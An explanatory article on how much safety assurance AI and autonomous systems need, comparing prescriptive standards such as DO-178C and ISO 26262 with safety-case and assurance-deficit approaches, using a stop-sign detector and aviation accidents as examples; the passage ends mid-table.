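# How Much Safety Assurance Is Enough for AI and Autonomous Systems

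## What safety assurance is and why its amount has to be decided

Safety assurance is the analysis, testing, review and extensive documentation that give people justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers do this work for flight controls, nuclear shutdown systems, railway signalling and medical devices, and now also for self-driving cars and other systems that get part of their behaviour from machine learning. A team could always do more, so somebody has to decide how much is enough, and engineers disagree about who that should be. Under a *prescriptive approach*, a standards committee or regulator lists in advance what a project must achieve or show at each grade of risk, and the project has done enough when it meets those requirements. Under a *justification-based approach*, the people doing the work must argue that they have done enough for their particular system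 and techniques.

The word "acceptably" is there because no useful system is free of risk. Someone has to set a threshold for acceptable risk before anyone can try to show that a system meets it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual sources for this threshold: the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the views of people who know the setting well.

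### The basic terms, applied to a road-sign detector

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that helps a driverless car find and obey stop signs. It works on video frames in two stages, first drawing a box around each object and then labelling each box. The detector learns what a stop sign looks like from images that people have boxed and labelled, rather than from a programmer's description. It may miss a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed, or mistake a 30 mph sign for a 60 mph one. It may also recognise a sign correctly but put it in the wrong place, which could cause a collision if the car brakes hard on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit.

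A *hazard* is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, and a missed stop sign contributes to one. To derive a requirement an engineer can check, Paterson and colleagues first decide how many missed signs per thousand miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They divide that number by the number of stop signs the car will meet in that distance to get a tolerable chance of missing any single sign. Each sign appears in many frames, so the car has many chances to detect it, but the car must detect it early enough to stop comfortably. They therefore require the detector to correctly detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. They also require the chance of reporting a nonexistent stop sign to be below 1% per frame, since needless stops make rear-end collisions more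 likely.

A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "The detector meets the 95% requirement on the roads where this car will drive." *Evidence* is any observation, measurement or experiment that bears on a claim, such as the detection rate on a set of test images. An *argument* connects the evidence to the claim. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an argument as a hierarchy in which evidence or smaller claims support each larger claim, up to a single claim at the top. For the detector, the smaller claims might be that the test images resemble the roads in question, that the labels on them are right, and that the measured rate is high enough. Without the claim about resemblance, a high score on the images gives little reason to trust the car on the road.

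A *safety case* is the whole structure in written form. *Principled Construction of Software Safety Cases* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) takes its definition from a British defence standard: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The argument therefore applies only to that environment. Paterson and colleagues imagine a British car trained on images from Germany. Its developers would have to remove the signs that do not occur on British roads.

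### Safety, confidence and effort

A system's safety, people's confidence in its safety, and the effort they put into assessing it are different things, though people often confuse them. The detector's safety depends on how many signs it will miss on the road and how much harm will result, whether or not anyone has measured this. Confidence depends on what people have good reason to believe about its safety. Effort is the hours, test images and pages of analysis they used to get those reasons.

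An excellent test score may justify only modest confidence. In *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) trained a traffic-sign classifier that recognised 98% of the construction signs in its test. They then treated the question of how far that figure supports the claim that the function is safe as a separate problem. The answer depends partly on sample size. If a detector finds 98 signs out of 100, someone who started with no opinion about its true rate could be 95% sure only that the rate lies between about 93% and 99%. If it finds 9,800 out of 10,000, the range shrinks to between 97.7% and 98.3%. The answer also depends on the test conditions. Herd and colleagues assume a working camera and weather within the specification, and a large sample of clear images provides no evidence that those assumptions will hold on a given night.

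The "confidence" score that learned models usually output is something different again. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of sign recognition on in-vehicle hardware, the model labelled a large decorative blue board at the roadside as a direction sign with 89% confidence, but gave only 52% to a blue directional board with an unfamiliar layout. An engineer needs evidence before relying on such a score, because it is itself an output of the component being examined.

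Bloomfield and Rushby treat confidence in assurance as a probability held by a person. An engineer who is 95% confident that the assurance work succeeded thinks there is a 5% chance that the system still contains faults. This 5% is not a failure rate, because a system with a fault may run for years before something triggers it.

Assurance effort can also be misdirected. In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly describe the accident of Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of the runway while landing at Warsaw in 1993, killing two of the 70 people on board. Spoilers and thrust reversers help to slow an aircraft on the runway, but deploying them in the air could be catastrophic, so the software allowed them only on the ground. In simplified form, it released the spoilers if there was more than 12 tons on each main landing gear or if the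 wheels were turning faster than 72 knots, and it released the reversers only on the weight condition. The aircraft touched down banked, with its weight on one side, and the wheel on the wet runway hydroplaned. Neither condition was met, and the pilots could not override the software. The software had done exactly what its detailed requirements specified, so no amount of further checking against those requirements would have revealed the problem.

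*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes a "large inductive gap" between assurance of the process that produced the software and the integrity of the software itself, which is roughly how dependably it performs its safety function. Careful work is a reason to expect safe software, but a weaker one than it may seem until someone explains how that work relates to the particular hazards.

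### Why the work stops short of certainty

Testing cannot settle whether the most critical systems are safe enough, because it would take too long. In commercial aviation, catastrophic failures must happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a system runs for *n* hours without failure, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is only about even. Reaching even odds for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Road vehicles are not much easier to test. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so a car meant to do ten times better would need about a billion test miles without a fatal accident to reach the same even odds.

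Aircraft do get certified, because engineers know how the system works before testing starts and have reasons to think it free of dangerous faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that this prior confidence makes each failure-free hour count for more. But the prior work also has limits. Hazard analysis depends on skill and can miss hazards, and reviewers make subjective judgements. A mathematical proof applies to a model of the software, so someone must still show that the model is accurate and that the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. An engineer can answer each of these doubts with more evidence, but then has to ask how far to trust that evidence. Every project has to stop at some point, and without an agreed rule, that point is likely to depend on the budget or the launch date. One proposed rule, ACARP ("as confident as reasonably practicable"), bases the decision on whether the cost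 of more confidence is out of proportion to the gain.

Learning from data makes the choice harder. With conventional software, engineers can write a detailed specification and check the code against it. Paterson and colleagues explain that example images replace much of that specification for the sign detector, but no set of images can include every scene the car will meet. A single high-definition frame contains more than six million values, and rain, fog, glare, damage and overhanging branches can all change them. A reviewer also cannot read the detector's behaviour from its numerical weights, which often number in the millions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the remaining basis for confidence as a hope that a system which works on its training examples will work on all similar ones. They prefer to trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that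 engineers can assure by conventional means, but this is difficult when the car depends on the learned part to see the sign at all.

### Confidence in proportion to risk

If certainty is out of reach, a sensible project will want more confidence where failure would matter more. Both camps accept this, and Hawkins, Habli and Kelly made it the last of what they call the "4+1" principles, which they drew from existing software safety standards and good practice. The first four concern what a developer has to show:

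1. The software safety requirements address the ways in which the software could contribute to hazards. Some infusion pumps read one keystroke as several, so that a rate of 10 mL an hour could become 100, and a requirement has to name that kind of failure to be of use against it.
2. The intent of those requirements survives as designers break them down into detail. At Warsaw it did not.
3. The software satisfies the requirements. Inadequate testing for brief false signals from the touchdown sensors contributed to the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose descent engines probably shut down too early.
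4. Developers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not foresee. On a Boeing 777 in 2005, the software forgot after a restart that one accelerometer had failed, and went back to using it when the backup failed too.

The "+1" applies to all four. The confidence with which developers establish them "shall be commensurate to the contribution of the software to system risk". The reason is as much economic as moral. Evidence costs money, and under this rule developers spend most of it where it reduces risk the most.

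Two examples show how the judgement works. The primary flight computer of the Boeing 777 is the only means of controlling the aircraft in pitch, roll and yaw, so it received the highest level of assurance, including triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a computerised system to protect the reactor and a separate hard-wired one. The two were judged unlikely to fail together, so the computerised system needed less evidence than it would have needed alone. The same reasoning applies to the sign detector. If the car also carries a reliable map of stop signs, a missed detection matters less and the detector needs less assurance, provided the map and the camera do not tend to fail at the same junctions.

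Many standards express the required confidence as an *assurance level*, a grade that depends on how much harm a failure could do and determines how demanding the assurance work must be. The criteria differ between standards. The aviation standard DO-178B (since replaced by DO-178C) puts more weight on severity, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 puts more on how much risk reduction the software has to provide, and the automotive standard ISO 26262 also considers whether the vehicle would remain controllable. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that there is still considerable debate about how to manage confidence.

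### Who decides what "commensurate" means

The principle leaves open how many test images, reviews or proofs a given risk calls for. A committee can decide this in advance for a whole class of systems. It can draw on an industry's experience, it treats competitors alike, and it stops a company that is short of money from justifying a lower standard to itself. But the committee has never seen the system in question. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, argue that evidence can be sufficient only in relation to specific, explicit safety claims. On that view, no one can judge whether ten thousand images are enough until someone states what they are meant to show. Herd and colleagues found no consensus in industry or research on which methods suffice to evaluate machine learning functions in safety-critical use, so there is little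 settled practice for a committee to write down or a practitioner to appeal to.

In practice the two approaches shade into each other, because a list can fix very different things. It could name a technique, for example a particular robustness test for the sign detector with a set number of foggy images. It could require an activity, such as testing by people independent of the developers, and leave the method open. Or it could state only an outcome. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network, took this last course in its objectives for autonomous systems. One objective in the version from SCSC (2022) reads "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated", which would cover the decorative blue board. The methods that accompany each objective are only examples. Users have to justify how they interpret words like "appropriate", and they may argue that an objective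 needs only superficial treatment in their case. That is a list, but it leaves most of the decision about effort to the practitioner. (SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) has since replaced the 2022 text.)

Adelard, a safety consultancy, makes a similar distinction for control systems. Its rule-based justification shows that a system complies with accepted rules, its goal-based justification shows directly that the system behaves as desired, and its risk-informed justification shows that the remaining risks are acceptable. Adelard uses goal-based justification where no suitable rules exist or where they would not give enough confidence.

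The first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, also mix the two. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), all manufacturers have the same fixed duties: they must have audited safety management systems, install equipment that records safety data, and monitor and report on their vehicles after release. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that it poses no unreasonable risk. According to the session report carried by GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the group that wrote the drafts told the forum in March that they relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

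## Prescriptive standards that set the amount of work by level

The best-known prescriptive document for software is DO-178C, which makers of civil aircraft and their suppliers use worldwide. Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, completed it in November 2011 as an update of DO-178B, from 1992. It is guidance rather than law. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes it as an acceptable way to show compliance with the regulations, but not the only one. A company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), also permits alternatives if they ensure an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves them.

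### How a project reaches "enough" under DO-178C

First, safety engineers outside the software team, who work on the whole aircraft, consider what would happen if a piece of software misbehaved in the worst possible way, and they pick one of five *failure conditions*. The most severe is "catastrophic", which could involve multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft, according to *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. Each failure condition corresponds to an assurance level from A to E, and each level has its own list of objectives. The objective counts in the table come from Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools.

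| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Code coverage required in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA project for the FAA, examines the objectives level by level. At Level D, developers must show that the software's high-level requirements comply with the wider system's requirements, that they are accurate and consistent, and that each can be traced to its origin. They must also show that the finished program meets those requirements and copes with abnormal inputs. Level C adds checks on the layers in between, the detailed low-level requirements and the source code, which account for much of the increase from 26 objectives to 62.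 Level B adds few new objectives but requires *independence* for many existing ones, meaning that someone other than an item's author must check it. The differences between Levels B and A all concern confidence in the software rather than further properties it must have.

The team then writes five plans, covering certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. In the first, the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, the team tells the authority how it intends to meet the objectives. As it works, the team produces requirements, test procedures, test results and records that trace one item to another. At a minimum, it submits the certification plan, an index identifying the exact version of the software, and a summary of what the team accomplished. The authority can inspect the rest. The software has had enough assurance once there is acceptable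 evidence for every objective at its level.

DO-178C describes activities for meeting its objectives, but an applicant may propose others, subject to the authority's approval. The coverage objectives allow less freedom, and they are the most concrete example of what a higher level adds.

Coverage measures how much of the code a team has exercised with tests derived from the requirements. An example of code to test is the simplified rule for the Airbus at Warsaw, which releases the spoilers if there is enough weight on the landing gear *or* the wheels are turning faster than 72 knots.

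- *Statement coverage* (Level C) requires the tests to run every statement at least once. One test can do this: put weight on the gear and see whether the spoilers come out.
- *Decision coverage* (Level B) requires the rule as a whole to come out both true and false. The tester adds a case with no weight and stationary wheels, in which the spoilers should stay in.
- *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC (Level A), requires the tester to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes a third test, with no weight on the gear and the wheels spinning fast.

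Suppose a programmer had typed 720 knots instead of 72. The first two tests would pass and the third would fail, so the extra work at Level A would find a real fault. But as the Airbus slid along the wet runway, both conditions were false. A tester running that case would have checked that the spoilers stayed in, as required, and recorded a pass.

### Levels in industry and on the road

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), tied to target failure rates. For a function in continuous use, Habli and colleagues give a range of one dangerous failure in a million hours to one in 100,000 hours for SIL 1, and one in a billion hours to one in 100 million hours for SIL 4. The standard also grades software techniques by SIL, so a technique may be recommended at one level and highly recommended at the next. ISO 26262 adapts this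 scheme to road vehicles. Engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how well the driver could control the vehicle. From these ratings they derive an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. MC/DC, for example, is highly recommended only at ASIL D.

These standards differ in how much they prescribe, since DO-178C mostly lists what developers must show and the other two mostly list techniques. But their users accept much the same assumption. According to *Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, both the developer and the assessor accept that software is as safe as required if the developer follows the process for its level.

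### The unwritten argument

Every form of certification rests on an argument that evidence justifies certain claims about safety, as *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) observes. Under a prescriptive standard most of that argument goes unwritten. Written out, it looks roughly like this:

1. The assurance level reflects the risk that the software poses.
2. Software that meets the more demanding objectives of a higher level has fewer dangerous faults.
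3. The listed objectives suit this system and the techniques used to build it.
4. Therefore, software that meets the objectives for its level is safe enough.

Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the argument in DO-178C from its text. They looked in particular for *warrants*, the reasons why a set of objectives should be sufficient for a conclusion. They mostly found none in DO-178C or its companion volume of explanations, so they had to fill the gaps with trivial statements, such as that meeting these objectives is sufficient for Level D because it is sufficient for Level D. The committee that wrote DO-178C had also tried to produce a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but not on why, and they agreed even less on why objectives were assigned to particular levels.

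The objectives may still be good, because experienced people can agree on a practice for different reasons. But someone who wants to use the list for a new kind of system can't check whether those reasons still hold without knowing what they were.

### Whether the level and the requirements are right

DO-178C does not tell developers how to set the level. The level and the requirements the software must meet both come from the separate safety assessment of the aircraft. Holloway and Graydon note that if safety engineers assign Level D to software that could bring down an aircraft, developers are more likely to introduce critical errors and to miss them. Meeting all 26 Level D objectives would not correct the mistake. Assigning too strict a level wastes effort that could have gone elsewhere.

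Holloway and Graydon found that the main argument in DO-178C infers safety entirely from correctness. In general this does not follow, since software can meet its requirements and still be dangerous. The inference works in aviation because a separate team is responsible for making sure the requirements are safe, and software developers must send that team any requirements they add. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would poorly serve an industry in which software developers write their own requirements. They also doubt that aviation can keep the safety team's work separate from software development as software takes over more functions.

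The accident record supports the view that the weakness lies in the requirements. In *Correctness by Construction*, a contribution to a 2020 mailing-list discussion, the software safety consultant Daniels wrote that he knew of no aircraft destroyed in passenger service because software implemented its requirements wrongly. He did know of several fatal accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen, including Warsaw and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

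The Boeing 777 incident of 2005 shows how both the requirements and the tests can miss a scenario. The aircraft had a unit that combined readings from six accelerometers and could keep working after some failed. Johnson and Holloway's *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* traces the incident to June 2001, when the fifth accelerometer failed and began to give falsely high readings, which the software correctly ignored. The unit recorded the fault in its maintenance memory but did not check that memory when it restarted, which happened whenever the aircraft's power was switched off and on. The failure did not trigger a cockpit message that would have forced a replacement, so the airline could leave the unit in place.

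On 1 August 2005, as the aircraft climbed out of Perth on autopilot, the sixth accelerometer failed too, and the software began using the fifth again. The instruments simultaneously warned the crew that the aircraft was close to stalling and close to its maximum speed. The aircraft pitched up, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots before the crew regained control and returned to Perth.

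The software complied with DO-178B. Other functions masked the fault in early versions. A later change removed that masking, and the fault then remained through several releases. Testing covered only the unit's original specification and requirements, which did not consider a failure with high readings followed by a restart and a second failure. This fits a gap that Holloway and Graydon found in the newer DO-178C, which relies on the documents supplied as evidence being complete but has no objective that directly requires developers to show that the requirements are complete.

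It is hard to say how much the standard is to blame. Johnson and Holloway acknowledge that the sequence was so unlikely that a team choosing tests by risk might also have skipped it. A second safeguard, which chose a middle value when readings disagreed, made the upset less severe, although analysts had earlier thought this safeguard unnecessary. The case does show that a project can meet its objectives without anyone asking whether a particular combination of failures is dangerous.

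### Whether more objectives mean fewer dangerous faults

The "inductive gap" that Habli and colleagues describe can be quantified. Before release, statistical testing can generally demonstrate a software failure rate of about one failure per 1,000 to 10,000 hours, but software whose failure could be catastrophic has to support a target of one per billion hours. Even if testing demonstrates the lower rate, careful process has to account for the remaining factor of 100,000. DO-178B states that developing software to a given level does not imply any failure rate, and that safety engineers may not use the level as a failure rate in their calculations.

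Habli and colleagues argue that this approach shifts attention from how often the software will fail to how much its developers know, and that substituting one for the other needs justification. Among the sceptics they cite, Felix Redmill called the processes assigned to each SIL "value judgements" about what would support a reasonable claim. John McDermid thought the evidence did not support the assumption that higher levels produce lower failure rates, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive. Habli and colleagues do not dismiss process, because it gives people grounds to trust the test results and proofs it produces.

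Direct evidence is scarce. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) provides the most pointed, citing a 2001 study by Andy German and Gavin Mooney of software already certified under DO-178B. They found no discernible difference between Level A and Level B in the anomalies that remained, many of which were serious and related to safety. Since MC/DC was the main difference between the two levels, the Council's committee inferred that it had not significantly improved testers' chances of finding serious defects. In a survey the committee also cites, 59% of respondents said MC/DC rarely revealed errors, 12% said it never did, and 75% found its cost and time substantial or nearly prohibitive.

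That is real but limited evidence against the idea that each higher level adds safety. Levels A and B are adjacent and have nearly identical lists of required work, so comparing them reveals little about the difference between A and D. Level A software may also be harder to write, so the extra work could have helped even if the number of anomalies was equal. A test that finds few errors late in a project may still have made programmers more careful earlier.

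The committee found a clearer failure in computer security, where the Common Criteria standard also grades products by level. Microsoft had Windows 2000 evaluated at the highest level that commercial products usually seek. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after release. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft's engineers analysed likely threats and ran automated checks on the code. Even before its Common Criteria evaluation, the newer system had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of Windows 2000. A plausible explanation is that evaluators concentrated on security features such as access control, while attackers exploited coding errors anywhere in the system. However, one of the committee's members had taken part in this work at Microsoft, so the comparison is not disinterested.

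Some people make extraordinary claims about dependability because they assume that following a particular process guarantees a certain level of it. The National Research Council committee called such claims "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". It recommended that developers state explicitly what they claim about a system, including the conditions it depends on, and supply evidence that others can assess independently. Developers could choose their own methods, but they would need expertise that the committee thought was in short supply.

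### Whether the list fits the system

A committee writes its list for the kinds of software its members know. Weaver and colleagues point out that the standards of their day emphasised new software written by conventional means. Those standards dealt poorly with automatic code generators and with off-the-shelf programs, whose buyers may have no record of how the software was developed. Standards bodies respond to new methods, but slowly. RTCA and EUROCAE took 19 years to replace DO-178B with DO-178C, which came with separate supplements on model-based development, object-oriented programming and mathematical proof.

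Even for familiar software, Holloway and Graydon could not judge in the abstract whether most of the supporting arguments in DO-178C were adequate. For example, the reason Level C needs three more properties of the requirements, if three are enough at Level D, depends on what a project's documents contain and how much confidence is needed. They therefore saw some merit in the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product, where an assessor can supply some of the judgement that the list leaves out.

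### The case for the list

Despite all this, certified aircraft software has an excellent record. The National Research Council committee, though critical of process compliance, reported that software had been implicated in only a handful of incidents and that many in the field credited the certification process. The committee suggested that much of the benefit of DO-178B might come from the safety culture it encourages, in which developers pay close attention to detail and welcome criticism because they know that lives depend on their code and that someone will check every step. If so, an objective can be worth meeting even when the activity it requires finds few faults.

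The record is evidence for the whole arrangement, which includes the separate safety assessment, redundant hardware, trained pilots, regulators and a cautious industry. It cannot show that any single objective is necessary, or that the list of objectives would work as well without the rest of the arrangement. But Daniels's observation that no passenger aircraft has been lost because software requirements were implemented wrongly strongly suggests that the industry has become very good at making software do what its requirements specify.

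A list also preserves experience. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, criticises people who treat compliance with standards as sufficient, since the standards are inconsistent with one another. He equally criticises those who build a safety argument from scratch and ignore the knowledge in the standards. A team writing its first flight-control program may not think of controlling which compiler version it uses, even though a different version can produce slightly different code. DO-178C covers this at level D and above. It thereby sets a minimum level of practice that a manager cannot argue away to save money.

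Predictability is a more limited advantage. A supplier can read the table, estimate the cost and expect its competitors to face the same requirements. But DO-178B was so imprecise that different evaluators reached very different results. In a survey cited by the National Research Council, 76% of respondents acknowledged inconsistency between approving authorities. Regulators responded with more guidance and special training for certifiers, which improved consistency and made the approach more prescriptive. The Council's committee also observed that medical devices, whose software had no uniform standard, had done worse than avionics. That comparison doesn't support simply removing the list, though the two industries differ in many other ways.

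### Where machine learning breaks the argument

The premise about risk holds fairly well when part of a system has learned its behaviour from data. Engineers can still ask what happens if the stop-sign detector misses a sign, and assign an ASIL based on the answer. The other two premises hold much less well for such systems.

Code coverage, for example, is weak evidence of how a neural network will behave. In a typical network, the program that processes an image is a short set of loops that multiply and add numbers, using weights stored in a separate file. A single photograph can run every statement. If the network replaces negative values with zero at each step, as many do, the same photograph will usually produce both outcomes of that comparison thousands of times. The code has hardly any compound conditions for MC/DC to examine. A tester could therefore reach full coverage of an object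 detector with one picture and still know almost nothing about how it will behave in fog. The coverage figure would also stay the same if the weights were changed, even if the new weights completely changed the detector's behaviour.

The traceability objectives have a similar problem. At Level C and above, developers have to show that the source code complies with low-level requirements. A neural network's individual weights can't be traced to requirements in this way, because training sets millions of them together. Reviewers can check the code that runs the network line by line, but the dangerous faults are likely to be in the weights or the training images.

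Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki examined the same problem for cars in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), when the standard made no provision for machine learning. They found that many of its software techniques assumed a program written as explicit instructions. The standard also expected developers to specify each component completely, but a training set cannot fully specify a component. Developers were also expected to break a function into parts and check each one, which they could not do if a single network turned camera images into steering commands. The researchers proposed adapting the standard rather than abandoning it.

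Standards bodies later responded with ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 for AI in road vehicles. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard.) It works alongside ISO 26262 and addresses things that code coverage cannot measure, including data quality and completeness, tests of trained models and monitoring after release. EASA is taking a similar approach in aviation, with separate objectives for machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for an assurance argument, so a carmaker has to explain why its images and tests are sufficient for the detector it has built.

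## Assurance deficits and how far they must be reduced

A carmaker that explains why its images and tests are sufficient also has to account for what they leave unknown. In *Software Safety Assurance – What Is Sufficient?* (2009), Hawkins and Kelly, of the University of York, base the whole decision on *assurance deficits*, which are gaps in knowledge that prevent total confidence in a safety claim. Every safety case has some. Under their method, developers look for deficits as they build the argument, judge how much each one matters, and then either reduce it or explain why it can stay. They have done enough when they have reduced or justified every deficit that they know of.

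### Finding deficits while building the argument

The method follows six steps that Kelly had earlier set out for writing a safety argument. After the fifth step, the writer returns to the first with a set of smaller claims, and repeats this until each claim is small enough for evidence to support directly. The sixth step is to support those claims with evidence.

Confidence can be lost at any step, so the developers check each one against five guidewords: *none*, *more*, *less*, *as well as* and *other than*. The idea comes from HAZOP, a technique in which chemical engineers ask what would happen if, for example, a pipe carried no flow or more flow than intended. In a safety argument, the developers use *none* to ask whether something is missing altogether, and *other than* to ask whether they have supplied the wrong thing. The table applies the guidewords to the stop-sign detector.

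| Step | Guideword | How the argument could lose confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | More | The claim covers all weather, but the team only ever planned to test in clear weather |
| 2. State the basis for the claim, such as definitions and setting | Less | The description of the roads leaves out temporary signs at roadworks |
| 3. Choose a strategy for supporting the claim | Other than | The argument goes through the times of day, when the real difficulty is visibility |
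| 4. State the basis for the strategy | None | Nobody explains why the chosen conditions cover everything that matters |
| 5. Break the claim into smaller claims | Less | There are claims about rain, glare and darkness, but none about fog |
| 6. Identify the evidence | As well as | The test images include some that the detector saw in training, which inflates its score |

It helps to do this early. If the developers notice the missing claim about fog before they collect their images, they can plan to film in winter, but a week before release they will be tempted to argue that fog is rare.

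### Weighing a deficit

Hawkins and Kelly judge the impact of a deficit by how much it weakens the claim it affects and how much the case for the system's safety depends on that claim. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, treats this much like ordinary risk assessment. Experts estimate how likely the claim is to be false and how much that would weaken the main safety argument. A large gap can therefore have a small impact, for example if a reliable map of stop signs backs up the camera.

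The developers then put each deficit in one of three classes:

- An *intolerable* deficit has so great a potential impact that nobody can justify the system while it remains, whatever it would cost to reduce.
- A *tolerable* deficit may remain if the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit.
- A *broadly acceptable* deficit matters so little that the developers need not work out the cost of removing it.

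The rule for the middle class of assurance deficits is ACARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable", which Hawkins and Kelly modelled on a British legal rule about risk.

### The ALARP rule

British employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could decline a measure only if there was "a gross disproportion between them". *ALARP "at a glance"*, written by the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), for its own staff, stresses that the test differs from an ordinary balancing of costs and benefits because the employer must take the measure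 unless it can show gross disproportion. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would plainly be disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

Most decisions don't need that calculation, because HSE expects employers to start by following recognised good practice. For harder cases, HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with 25 years of life left and a one in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. At 2003 values, the expected harm over those 25 years is £9,283. HSE multiplies this by a *disproportion factor*, which it thinks is unlikely to exceed 10 here, and concludes that it might be reasonable to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

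HSE has no formula for the factor, but it reports that its nuclear inspectors start from up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. A company's ability to pay does not count. If the more protective option is reasonably practicable, HSE will not accept a less protective one because it is much cheaper. An employer also cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk.

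In *Interpreting ALARP*, Menon, Bloomfield and Clement (2013) express the rule as a comparison between designs. Suppose a design has risk *R* and cost *C*, and an alternative has cost *C′* and a lower risk *R′*. The original design fails the rule if the alternative is cheaper, or if the alternative costs more but the reduction in risk per extra pound, (*R* − *R′*) / (*C′* − *C*), is above an agreed threshold.

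ACARP replaces the reduction in risk with a gain in confidence, and Hawkins and Kelly admit that the two are not quite alike. A guard on a machine makes an injury less likely, whereas testing the detector on another thousand images does not change the detector. Menon and colleagues, who worked at Adelard, also point out that greater confidence in an estimate of risk does not change the risk, though the work of gaining that confidence may change the estimate.

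Testing makes people safer only if somebody acts on the results, for example by retraining the detector or keeping the car off certain roads. One reasonable way to value a test is to multiply its chance of revealing a fault by the harm that people could then avoid. A team also has to compare the test with other uses of the money. It might spend the same sum on foggy test images or on a map of stop signs, and a good map would reduce the risk even if the detector had no hidden fault.

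### Two deficits in the sign detector

All the figures in this example are invented. A team has tested its detector on 10,000 images, and the detector found 98% of the signs. Only 12 of those images show fog, although the team intends the car to drive in fog. The team has also never checked whether its labelling tool shifts the boxes slightly when it saves them.

The overall score barely reflects performance in fog, since missing all 12 foggy signs would have lowered it by only 0.12 percentage points. Finding all 12 would not be very reassuring either, because a detector that finds only 78% of signs in fog still has about a one in twenty chance of finding all 12. To rule out a rate below 95% with the same confidence, the team would need 59 foggy images with no misses. Those images would have to come from different places and days, because successive frames from one drive are nearly the same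 test repeated. The deficit is intolerable because the claim about fog is almost unsupported and this car has no other source of information about stop signs.

The labelling tool is a much smaller worry. A shift of a few pixels would hardly affect whether a sign counts as detected. A larger shift would show up in the team's track tests, where surveyors measured the position of each sign separately. The team can class this deficit as broadly acceptable.

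Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to deal with a deficit. For the fog, the team could change the design by adding a map, or change how people use the car by ruling out journeys in fog. It could also add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, such as trials on a track with fog machines, or strengthen the evidence it already has by filming more foggy roads. The first two would reduce the risk itself, which is a reason to consider them before paying for more tests.

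Suppose the team chooses to film. The table compares three successive filming campaigns with an audit of the labelling tool. The expected gain is the chance that a hidden fault exists, times the loss if it does, times the chance that the work finds it, assuming the team fully repairs any fault it finds.

| Work (all figures invented) | Chance of a hidden fault | Loss if it exists | Chance the work finds it | Expected gain | Cost | Cost ÷ gain |
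|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fog campaign | 10% | £20 million | 80% | £1,600,000 | £400,000 | 0.25 |
| Second fog campaign | 2.2% | £20 million | 50% | £217,000 | £400,000 | 1.8 |
| Third fog campaign | 1.1% | £20 million | 50% | £110,000 | £400,000 | 3.6 |
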